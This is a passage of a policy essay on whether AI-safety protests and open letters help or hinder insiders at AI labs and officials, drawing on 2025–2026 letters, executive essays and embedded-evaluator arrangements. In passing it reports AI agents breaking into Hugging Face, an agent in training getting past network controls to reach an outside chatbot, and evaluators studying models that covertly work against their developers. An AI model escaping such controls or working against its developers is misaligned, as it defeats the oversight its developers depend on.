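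Both mechanisms probably have little effect on the general public at present, because people cannot recoil from a radical group, or compare moderates with it, if they have never heard of it. After the M25 blockade, 92% of the British public said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. By contrast, the 2026 AI marches in London drew hundreds of people. In a 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab described protests about AI as scattered, local and directed at particular harms, and not yet joined into a movement as climate campaigns once were. Most moderate AI organisations also aren't seeking the kinds of support these studies measure. CeSIA, for example, wants a handful of officials to read its memos, rather than donations or rally attendance from the French public, and no experiment on the radical flank effect has used officials as subjects.

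### What a mass movement on AI would ask for

Leicht also objects to a popular movement on AI because he expects it to drift away from catastrophic risk, even if it behaves impeccably. Movements form around a few fixed demands, but AI safety has to keep changing its demands as the technology changes. He thinks a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or for rules triggered by a fixed amount of training computation, would be unworkable by now. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their followers because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Members of an AI movement can't see whether the risk of an AI takeover has gone down, so they have no way to judge a change of direction and are apt to treat it as betrayal.

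He also argues that the movement would recruit people angry about jobs, electricity, inequality or technology companies in general, and that those concerns could come to dominate it. Lawmakers could then satisfy the demand for "AI regulation" with measures that do little about the dangers safety advocates care most about.

Experiments with messages support his view of what moves people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Social Change Lab's preregistered trial of March 2026 found a similar pattern among 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction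 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so some of them acted as well as saying they would. The scores show how the harms compare with one another, not what share of people would act on each.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* takes this as a reason to build a movement around everyday harms. It argues that a roused public will demand structural rules, which will also reduce catastrophic risks. Leicht sees much the same public mood but expects people to demand other things. The evidence does not settle which view is right, because a trial that measures who signs a petition cannot show what a legislature does with it. Leicht proposes backing narrow organisations that speak for particular groups of people, such as Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. If one of these organisations misbehaves,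 the damage should be limited to that organisation, since few people would associate it with AI safety.

Leicht wants moderates to look separate from radicals, which is in some tension with advice from climate research. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* suggests that radical and moderate groups do best when they stress similar grievances, because moderates can then use the attention that radicals attract. A movement could perhaps follow both pieces of advice if its groups stressed similar grievances but kept their money and organisations separate. However, a group that worries publicly about extinction and one that campaigns on children's safety would have trouble sounding alike.

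### How much a small effect could matter

In the invented example used earlier to illustrate the test for complements, the inside route had a 0.30 chance of success. Suppose, generously, that this chance moves in proportion to public support for moderate groups, and that a campaign raises that support by as much as support for Friends of the Earth rose around the M25 blockade, from 50.3% to 52.9%. The insiders' chance then rises to about 0.316. That is far below the 0.375 needed for the two strategies to be complements if the campaign has a 0.2 chance of winning by itself, but above the 0.306 or so needed if the campaign's chance is 0.02. If support fell by the same amount, the insiders' chance would drop to about 0.284, just under the 0.286 at which the campaign with a 0.02 chance does more harm than good. If a pause is unlikely, a five per cent relative shift in support in either direction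 is enough to determine whether the campaign was worth having, and most of the studies here were too small to detect such a shift reliably.

Someone could run the experiment on AI groups fairly cheaply. Participants would read about an AI policy institute by itself, alongside a group that marches for a pause, or alongside one that blockades a laboratory. Each version would need about 800 people to detect an effect of the size Simpson found. Half of the participants who read about two groups would also learn that both get most of their money from the same foundation, and comparing their responses with the other half's would directly test Leicht's claim.

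## How outside pressure changes what people inside AI companies will say

Campaigners who defend protest often have in mind the few thousand people who build the most capable models and the handful who run the companies, rather than the general public. They argue that outside pressure makes these insiders more willing to give warnings, which lawmakers would find hard to dismiss.

### From the protester to the chief executive

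In theory, when outsiders take an extreme position, such as calling for a ban on superintelligence, it becomes easier to voice a milder one, such as wanting the option to slow down. Some company staff would then voice it, and eventually the executives would too.

The second step relies on contrast, since an engineer who asks for more testing sounds moderate next to a hunger striker. Simpson's experiments give some reason to doubt this effect, because a radical demand did not improve the moderates' standing. However, the participants were not managers judging their own employees.

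Staff may also keep quiet because they fear standing alone. In 2025, a former OpenAI employee described this as herd behaviour, in which nearly everyone watches everyone else instead of acting on their own beliefs. This person had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, even while roughly indifferent about leaving the company.

A small push from outside might lead many people inside a lab to speak. Suppose 12 people will speak whatever their colleagues do, 30 more will speak once ten people have, and another 100 will speak once forty have. The 12 bring in the 30, and those 42 bring in the 100, so 142 people speak. If only nine people start, nobody joins them. A campaign could therefore change many minds inside a lab with no visible result, and then changing a few more could lead many people to speak.

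A chief executive who calls for restraint looks weak to investors when the public is indifferent, but responsible when voters are worried. Labs also compete for a small pool of researchers, some of whom care how their employer behaves. This gives staff leverage over management, but Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, expects them to lose it over time and urges them to organise now.

Outside pressure can also make insiders unite in defense of their company. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Many people had seen the removal as a coup by those concerned about AI safety. The pressure came from directors rather than protesters, but staff may respond to a protest in the same way if they think their company is under attack.

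Managers can also restrict what employees say. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. A shift in public opinion helps someone who has signed such an agreement only if it makes the company ashamed to enforce it.

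### The 2025 argument over what lab researchers should say

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Neel Nanda, who does safety research at Google DeepMind, argued about this mechanism online in 2025. Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development worldwide.

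Soares wanted lab researchers to say not only that the risks are large, but also that they would prefer every lab, including their own, to be shut down, and that they do the work only because others are allowed to. Elected officials had told him they noticed that the labs never say this. Nanda doubted that a handful of safety researchers would make a difference when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, already says such things and the chief executives do not. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees signed up to such a statement.

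Soares agreed that 50 might be too many to hope for, but thought that 12 respected people in one lab would shift the Overton window there and eventually make it easier for the lab's leaders to speak. He expected labs to be easier to move than policy circles, where people can say that the labs obviously don't believe their own warnings. The figure of 12 is his guess.

Nanda replied that a press office protects the company's image and often wants the right to edit a podcast before it goes out. A researcher who keeps embarrassing the company probably wouldn't be fired, but would lose permission to speak to the media. He worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them on particular decisions, which he thought had already happened to some extent. He recommended memos and internal channels instead. Soares conceded that these were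 probably better for researchers with no public profile, but thought that well-known researchers who sound cheerful on podcasts mislead the public about how bad the situation is.

Both men accepted that the window could move. Nanda said it had already moved a lot, so he and his colleagues could say a fair amount about the dangers being real. He didn't say what had moved it.

### From the pause letter to the protests

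The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023 asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. In late May, all three company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

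The pause letter made an extreme demand, and company executives made a concession within ten weeks, as the claim predicts. But the executives did not wait for their staff to speak first, and the sentence they signed was as alarming as anything in the letter, though it asked for nothing specific. The Center for AI Safety said that people find it hard to voice worries about the worst risks, and that it wanted to make known how many experts shared them. That describes a fear of standing alone, which may have had nothing to do with the pause letter. GPT-4 had also come out about a week before the letter and alarmed people inside and outside the labs, so it may have prompted the executives to speak.

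The outsiders went further in 2025. Soares and Yudkowsky published their book in September, and in October the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time AI Safety Newsletter reported on it, but no head of a frontier lab had. The next long statement from a frontier lab head, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, told readers to avoid "doomerism". Amodei was complaining about the voices of 2023 and 2024, not the book, and he went on to describe grave risks at length. Still, after the most extreme public campaign so far, the most safety-minded of the chief executives distanced himself from the campaigners.

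Protesters have also gone directly to the companies. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought one-day protests were too easy to ignore. That autumn, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat allegedly made by an activist, Transformer reported. The activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The lockdown gave staff who were there a reason to side with one another against outside critics, though nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

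Trazzi later led marches on the companies' headquarters with a more modest demand, that each chief executive formally promise to pause if everyone else does. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* calls these marches slightly surreal, because several of the executives had already informally said something close to this and never followed up. Trazzi claims, without offering evidence, to have seen private messages relating to the views of two of them. If the executives already held this view, the marchers were trying to get them to state it formally. That is a smaller change than persuading them, and pressure is better suited to achieving it.

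### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

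The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 a day later. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

This is more than twenty times the number that would have shocked Nanda, who also signed, but the signatories agreed to a much weaker sentence than the one he and Soares had argued about. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the launch-day list, includes the 70 comments that signatories left to explain themselves. Fewer than ten come close to what Soares wanted. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls the industry's project "insane and suicidal" without international governance. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown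 in the near future, and Luke Bennett of Anthropic thinks there is nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. Among the others, Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, does not think the present pace is dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warns that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good.

Most of the commenters explain what moved them by describing their own work or the competition between companies. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, writes that models do more of his team's work every month. Matthew Rahtz has evaluated AI capabilities at Google for three years, and the recent pace shocked him. Nobody mentions a protest, the book or an earlier open letter. One person, Walker Smith of Meta, mentions the breach of Hugging Face.

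Some of the comments support the idea that people fear standing alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Jeff Klingner of Google writes that coordination becomes possible once people in the labs, in America and in China, see that the others also want to slow down. Seeing other people's names may also have made signatories more willing to give their own. In 2026, 23.5% of the launch-day signatories were anonymous, compared with 46% of the group of 13 in 2024. The comparison makes the 2026 signatories look braver than they were, though, because signing beside your own chief executive takes less courage than accusing him.

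After more than a thousand names were published, the number of signatories rose 8% in about a day, from 1,134 to 1,224, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) still put it at "more than 1,200" on 30 July. If fear had been the main obstacle to signing, publishing the names should have brought in many more. Perhaps the organisers had already reached nearly everyone inclined to sign.

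Outsiders did help in one documented way. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight and Encode, helped organise the letter. When an organiser collects signatures before publishing any of them, nobody has to go first, which removes the problem in the example with the 12 and the nine. Encode, which did this work out of public view, is one of the narrow groups that Leicht wants funders to back instead of a mass movement. So the outside help with the best evidence behind it came from the moderate part of the movement and did not depend on anyone's extremism.

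### Amodei's change of position and the replies

Amodei's writings are the best record of one insider's position changing, because he published four long pieces in 2026 and explained his reasons in them. In June, before the breach, he called for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with mandatory third-party testing of the most capable models and a government power to block their release. He explained that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had earlier asked only for measures like transparency laws because these "felt like all that was possible". By this account, the Overton window had limited what they asked for. He credited the change to evidence of what AI can do, above all Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments. He also thought it was too early for the stricter measures that he might one day support.

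Three months later he no longer thought so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that "two things" had convinced him over the past few months. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises them as AI's growing ability to build better AI and the breach of Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states where they can.

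The chief executive gave two reasons, and neither was a campaign. But he had blamed campaigners for a backlash in January, so he had an obvious motive not to thank them in September, and his silence is weak evidence that they had no influence. His stated reasons are more useful. The ability he singled out in June was hacking, and his position changed again after AI agents had attacked a real company.

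The timing slightly supports the claim that staff speak out first. Mint notes that Amodei's essay appeared days after Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had signed the July letter, and his post "broke containment", as one commentator in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* put it, reaching musicians and politicians who don't normally follow the subject. Amodei probably did not write a long essay with a three-part plan in a few days, but the warnings may have affected when he published it.

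Altman had shifted his position earlier. He did not sign the July letter, but in a podcast that week he said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to give society time to adapt. InfoCity's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний просят власти США замедлить развитие отрасли* (2026) reports that he called the breach the first safety incident he had felt viscerally and said he was a little surprised others had not reacted the same way. In September he agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", adding that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks and would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but expected much less than Amodei had asked for. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities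 back from the public.

Money may also explain some of this. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering. A company preparing to sell shares gains from looking responsible, and a call for everyone to slow down barely constrains it until somebody enforces the slowdown. This motive doesn't explain the change between June and September very well, since Anthropic had wanted to look responsible all along.

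Insiders soon faced the accusation that Leicht had expected shared funding to invite. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the week of Amodei's essay, President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy. On 29 October, Wang (2026) alleged in the Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that effective altruists, a movement that has long funded AI safety work, had planned the push for a slowdown through a network of political committees, charities and advocacy groups. Wang's account is hostile, and some of what it calls a plot may be the ordinary organising needed to get more than a thousand people to sign the same text, but the accusation can hurt insiders even if it is unfair.

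Amodei continued to speak publicly despite outside pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken towards them. But he distanced himself from some of those who fear AI most, criticising people who treat its development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

### Campaigns or incidents

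At first sight, the events of July fit Charbel-Raphael's view that incidents move people more than open letters do. The employees published their letter while commentators were still calling the breach "last week's incident", and InfoCity reports flatly that the breach prompted the letter. Asking people afterwards will not settle whether it did, because they often misremember the order of events. One ChinaTalk speaker, looking back from September, placed the letter before the breach.

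Several statements made before the breach are better evidence. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, one of the signatories, published an essay on restraining AI development in March 2026. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its June research on AI systems that improve themselves, which had already led it to call for tools to pace development. Amodei demanded binding rules the same month. The breach therefore cannot have given these people the idea, though it may well explain why so many people signed the letter so quickly.

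The letter's wording also suggests that the breach did not inspire it, since the signatories gave automated AI research as their reason and did not mention agents escaping from a test. They also avoided the campaigners' vocabulary. Zvi thinks that writing "pace" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown" helped make the letter possible, and that "stop" would have lost many signatures. Soares called "pace" a weasel word and said the letter should have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control, though he was glad the statement existed.

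The substance is closer to what outsiders had asked for. The signatories want an international arrangement because they think nobody will stop alone. PauseAI's treaty and Trazzi's demand for a conditional promise rest on the same reasoning. But this argument is also the labs' standard excuse for carrying on, so their staff did not need to learn it from protesters.

An OpenAI signatory who posts as viemccoy came nearest to describing a contrast effect. In remarks that Zvi collected, viemccoy called the letter "the first of this sort" that seemed reasonable, opposed stopping AI altogether, and said that recent events had shown a need for more work on alignment. The earlier, more extreme letters may have made this one look sensible by comparison, or viemccoy may just have disliked them. Because viemccoy also cited recent events, the remarks support both the contrast effect and those events as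 explanations.

The companies can also be compared, since they all learned of the breach at about the same time. Zvi reproduces Andrew Trask's count from the evening of 28 July, which uses employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees (rounded) | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,200 | 199 |

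The share of staff who signed at each company follows how many had joined because they were already worried, and perhaps also whether the chief executive signed. The breach itself does not seem to have been the main cause, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face but its staff signed at a third of Anthropic's rate. Protest does not explain the differences either, because DeepMind had a hunger striker at its door and its staff signed at the lowest rate. The figures are rough, as LinkedIn counts salespeople along with researchers and the organisers may have had better contacts at Anthropic. Even so, they suggest that both campaigns and incidents mainly affect people who were already partly convinced.

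The organisers could largely settle the question of timing by publishing the date of each signature. Bloomberg reported that the letter was circulating before its release. If several hundred people had signed before the breach became public, the breach cannot have been the main cause. If a few dozen had signed by then and the count jumped within a day, Charbel-Raphael is right about this case. Neither result would show whether years of campaigning had made the signatories more likely to react.

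That last possibility would make campaigns and incidents complements. Charbel-Raphael notes that the officials whom Mythos alarmed about cyberattacks did not change their minds about biological weapons or loss of control. People who hear about an incident still need someone to explain what it is an example of, and outsiders had spent years describing AI systems that escape their makers' control. In ChinaTalk's account, public anger in mid-August was still mostly about data centres, and the breach became a large public issue only as that anger merged with the safety argument. By September Soares was on Tucker Carlson's show and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who quit in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, was on Joe Rogan's. The breach gave the campaigners a far larger audience than they had found for themselves. Campaigns could plausibly affect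 how insiders respond to an incident too, but there is much less evidence for this, since hardly any of the insiders who have explained themselves mention a campaign.

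## How company staff and officials turn outside demands into practice

A company's leaders may give in to outside pressure without knowing what to do next. Marchers can ask a lab to pause, or to let outsiders check its models, but someone has to decide which training runs stop, who counts as an outsider and which files that person may open. The second argument that the strategies help one another is that insiders do this work. They know which version of a demand their organisation can carry out, they write the draft, and they are present when somebody proposes to cut a clause at the last minute.

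This help can look modest. Charbel-Raphael says his memos to ministries often tell an official that a measure carries no political risk because another official document already uses the same wording. He calls the opposite approach "the bazooka", in which a visitor delivers an urgent message without asking what the official is working on that month. He thinks this is tolerable in a parliament with hundreds of members, but that in an executive where three or four connected people matter, one bad meeting can end the visitor's access.

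### What ten employees could do

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues for having such people inside AI companies in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a rushed company whose leaders occasionally mention AI risk but do not take seriously the possibility that their models will work against them. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

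Their safety measures must therefore use little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%, and must not slow anyone else down, or colleagues will undo them. Within those limits, the ten could collect evidence of danger, build safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, and do some alignment research. Shlegeris thinks they could reduce the risk substantially and wants every major developer to employ at least a few such people. Researchers elsewhere can help now by developing techniques that a small team could run with few resources.

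Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unchanged, since even asking another team for information takes up that team's time. He also thought the budget was too generous. Ten people among about 1,000 researchers are 1% of the staff, but he expected a careless company to give them perhaps 0.3% of its computing power, which he thought was still enough for useful work. Other readers pointed out that the company could stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or restrict its most dangerous project to a small trusted group. Shlegeris accepted that some of the ten would need more political skill than AI safety researchers usually have.

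Outsiders could loosen these limits. The ten employees can install only measures that burden their colleagues little, because they cannot make anyone accept more. If customers or regulators start asking how the company monitors its AI agents, managers have a reason to accept a more burdensome system that the ten propose. Outsiders in turn need the evidence that the ten collect, although one reader warned that an irresponsible company might forbid the ten to publish it. If this is right, the two strategies strengthen each other, most clearly at the least responsible companies. But the ten employees are hypothetical, and real demands have had more mixed results.

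### Google and Project Maven

Google had a contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to leave the project and to publish a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later Pichai published a set of AI Principles.

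The principles gave the staff less than they had asked for. Pichai promised that Google would not build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and recruitment. Google could keep that promise and still sell to the Pentagon. It may also have made the promise to end the protest with as few concessions as possible.

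Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the new principles by pointing to global competition over AI, in which they thought democracies should lead.

The staff almost certainly changed what Google did in 2018. The company was carrying out the contract and had announced no plan to drop it, but it gave way about two months after the letter became public. The effect outside Google was smaller, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. The case is also weak evidence on whether insiders and outsiders help each other, because the employees made the demand themselves, knew about the contract, and were needed by Google.

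### Promises to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after an open letter called for every lab to stop for half a year. The company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. Unlike the immediate halt for all labs that the letter called for, Anthropic's would apply only to itself and begin only if its own tests showed a problem. The idea came more from ARC Evals, a group of outside evaluators now called METR, than from the letter. ARC Evals was urging companies to adopt such policies and advised Anthropic on this one. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so the company might well have written a similar policy without the letter.

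Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and weakened the promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that no single company could meet the strictest requirements by itself. This argument is serious, and treaty campaigners make it too. But the new condition makes Anthropic least likely to pause when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to skip safety work.

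Anthropic also committed to publishing regular Risk Reports, which outsiders can review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in remarks quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interpreting Anthropic's policy and METR's findings as showing that the company had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

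Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, along with new safety and security measures. He did not mention a pause. The policy therefore still gives outsiders a published standard to hold the company to, but much less reason to expect a pause.

In 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and by its own account in *Path to Astra*, the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got past network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools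 by its most capable models.

PauseAI had been asking for a pause for three years, but OpenAI attributed both halts to the behaviour of its own agents. It also decided when to restart. In August it resumed after tightening its controls, and in September it said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. No campaigner or regulator set these conditions or had the power to check that OpenAI had met them. OpenAI would probably have stopped without any campaign, but staff knowledge clearly mattered, since someone had to identify which kinds of training and tool use were dangerous.

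### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders have part of the access that a company's employees have. These partial insiders may test unreleased models, read training records or talk to engineers, but they hold no shares in the company and remain free to criticise it. The company chooses how much access to give them. An evaluator given a finished model but not its training data, for example, can find bad behaviour without learning what caused it.

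METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests the most capable AI models, has long been the best-known partial insider. It used to complain that companies would not share enough for a proper evaluation, but for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

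Anthropic took 33 days to bring in independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can complain publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the evaluators as they would colleagues working on alignment risk.

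OpenAI took 65 days, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company and period | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or some details of model design |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can speak to |
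| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI pre-approves models, documents and researchers |
| METR | OpenAI, first phase | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI, period not announced | Training runs, studied through the model's internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

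Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the length of each organization's assignment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports the limits on Transluce and on METR's work at OpenAI. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI's terms give outside assessors much less access than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI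 told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement.

Apollo did win some protection in its terms with OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Protesters are unlikely to think of asking for rules like these, but without them a company could hide an awkward result by declining to comment.

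The access at Anthropic has its own weaknesses. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has too many friends at the companies and holds no power that Anthropic cannot take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify evaluators with such ties. Anthropic published its terms a month after this criticism appeared, and the right to publish without approval answers part of it. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and no law obliges it to act on what METR finds.

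METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on deep access to the company, concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removals in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Even so, METR's inside access gave outsiders something concrete to campaign about, and NPR reports that the findings prompted calls for new rules on AI that builds better AI.

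McCandlish says that work on that assessment began well before the September pledge and is separate from it, so the pledge does not deserve the credit. Anthropic had already worked with METR on several Risk Reports, and some version of outside review would have continued without the pledge. The pledge probably added a permanent team with office space and its own right to publish.

The pledge mattered more for OpenAI, though it is hard to say how much. After the Hugging Face breach, the company let two METR researchers and one from another non-profit work on its premises, at first for two days and eventually for six. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than their own. Four months of inside access for Apollo is a large improvement. Altman made his promise after Amodei made his, which suggests that his rival's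 example influenced him.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as forced to act by political pressure, since the company linked the assessments to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside assessment it had signed. California had also just sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state described as a loss of control. Mowshowitz thinks nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. He notes that the announcement mentioned the Accord but not Altman's pledge, and suspects the company is retreating to the Accord, the weaker of its two promises. On either reading, outside pressure led OpenAI to let evaluators in, but OpenAI's own people decided how little "employee-like" would mean in practice.

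Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published in September 2026, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

### PauseAI and Google DeepMind's testing promises

In 2025 PauseAI tried a narrower kind of pressure by holding Google to an existing promise. At the Seoul summit the year before, Google had promised to be open about how it tests its models and how outsiders take part. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety document that normally comes with a new model, and the document appeared some weeks later. At the end of June, PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London office and accused Google of breaking its promise. A volunteer says the campaign considered how DeepMind's staff would feel, which makes sense, because employees can defend an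 existing promise more easily than they can propose a new one. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same accusation. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments.

Google's testing did change after the protest. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Google said Britain's AI Security Institute had received early access and outside firms, including Apollo, had assessed the model. This is close to what PauseAI wanted. But that summer Google had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, so it had reason to do this without any protest. The late safety document isn't evidence of PauseAI's influence either, because Google published it before the demonstration. A DeepMind employee who sat in the meetings about testing could say whether anyone mentioned the protest or the letter.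 Without that testimony, PauseAI can take credit for the parliamentarians' letter but not for the change in testing.

### CeSIA and the Hiroshima questions

The Hiroshima AI Process began among the G7 countries, and the OECD now runs its reporting framework, a list of questions for AI companies to answer publicly. Charbel-Raphael says that CeSIA got questions added about whistleblower protection and about the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become unreasonable. Outsiders often demand both kinds of disclosure. CeSIA contributed by knowing that officials were revising the questionnaire and offering them wording they could use.

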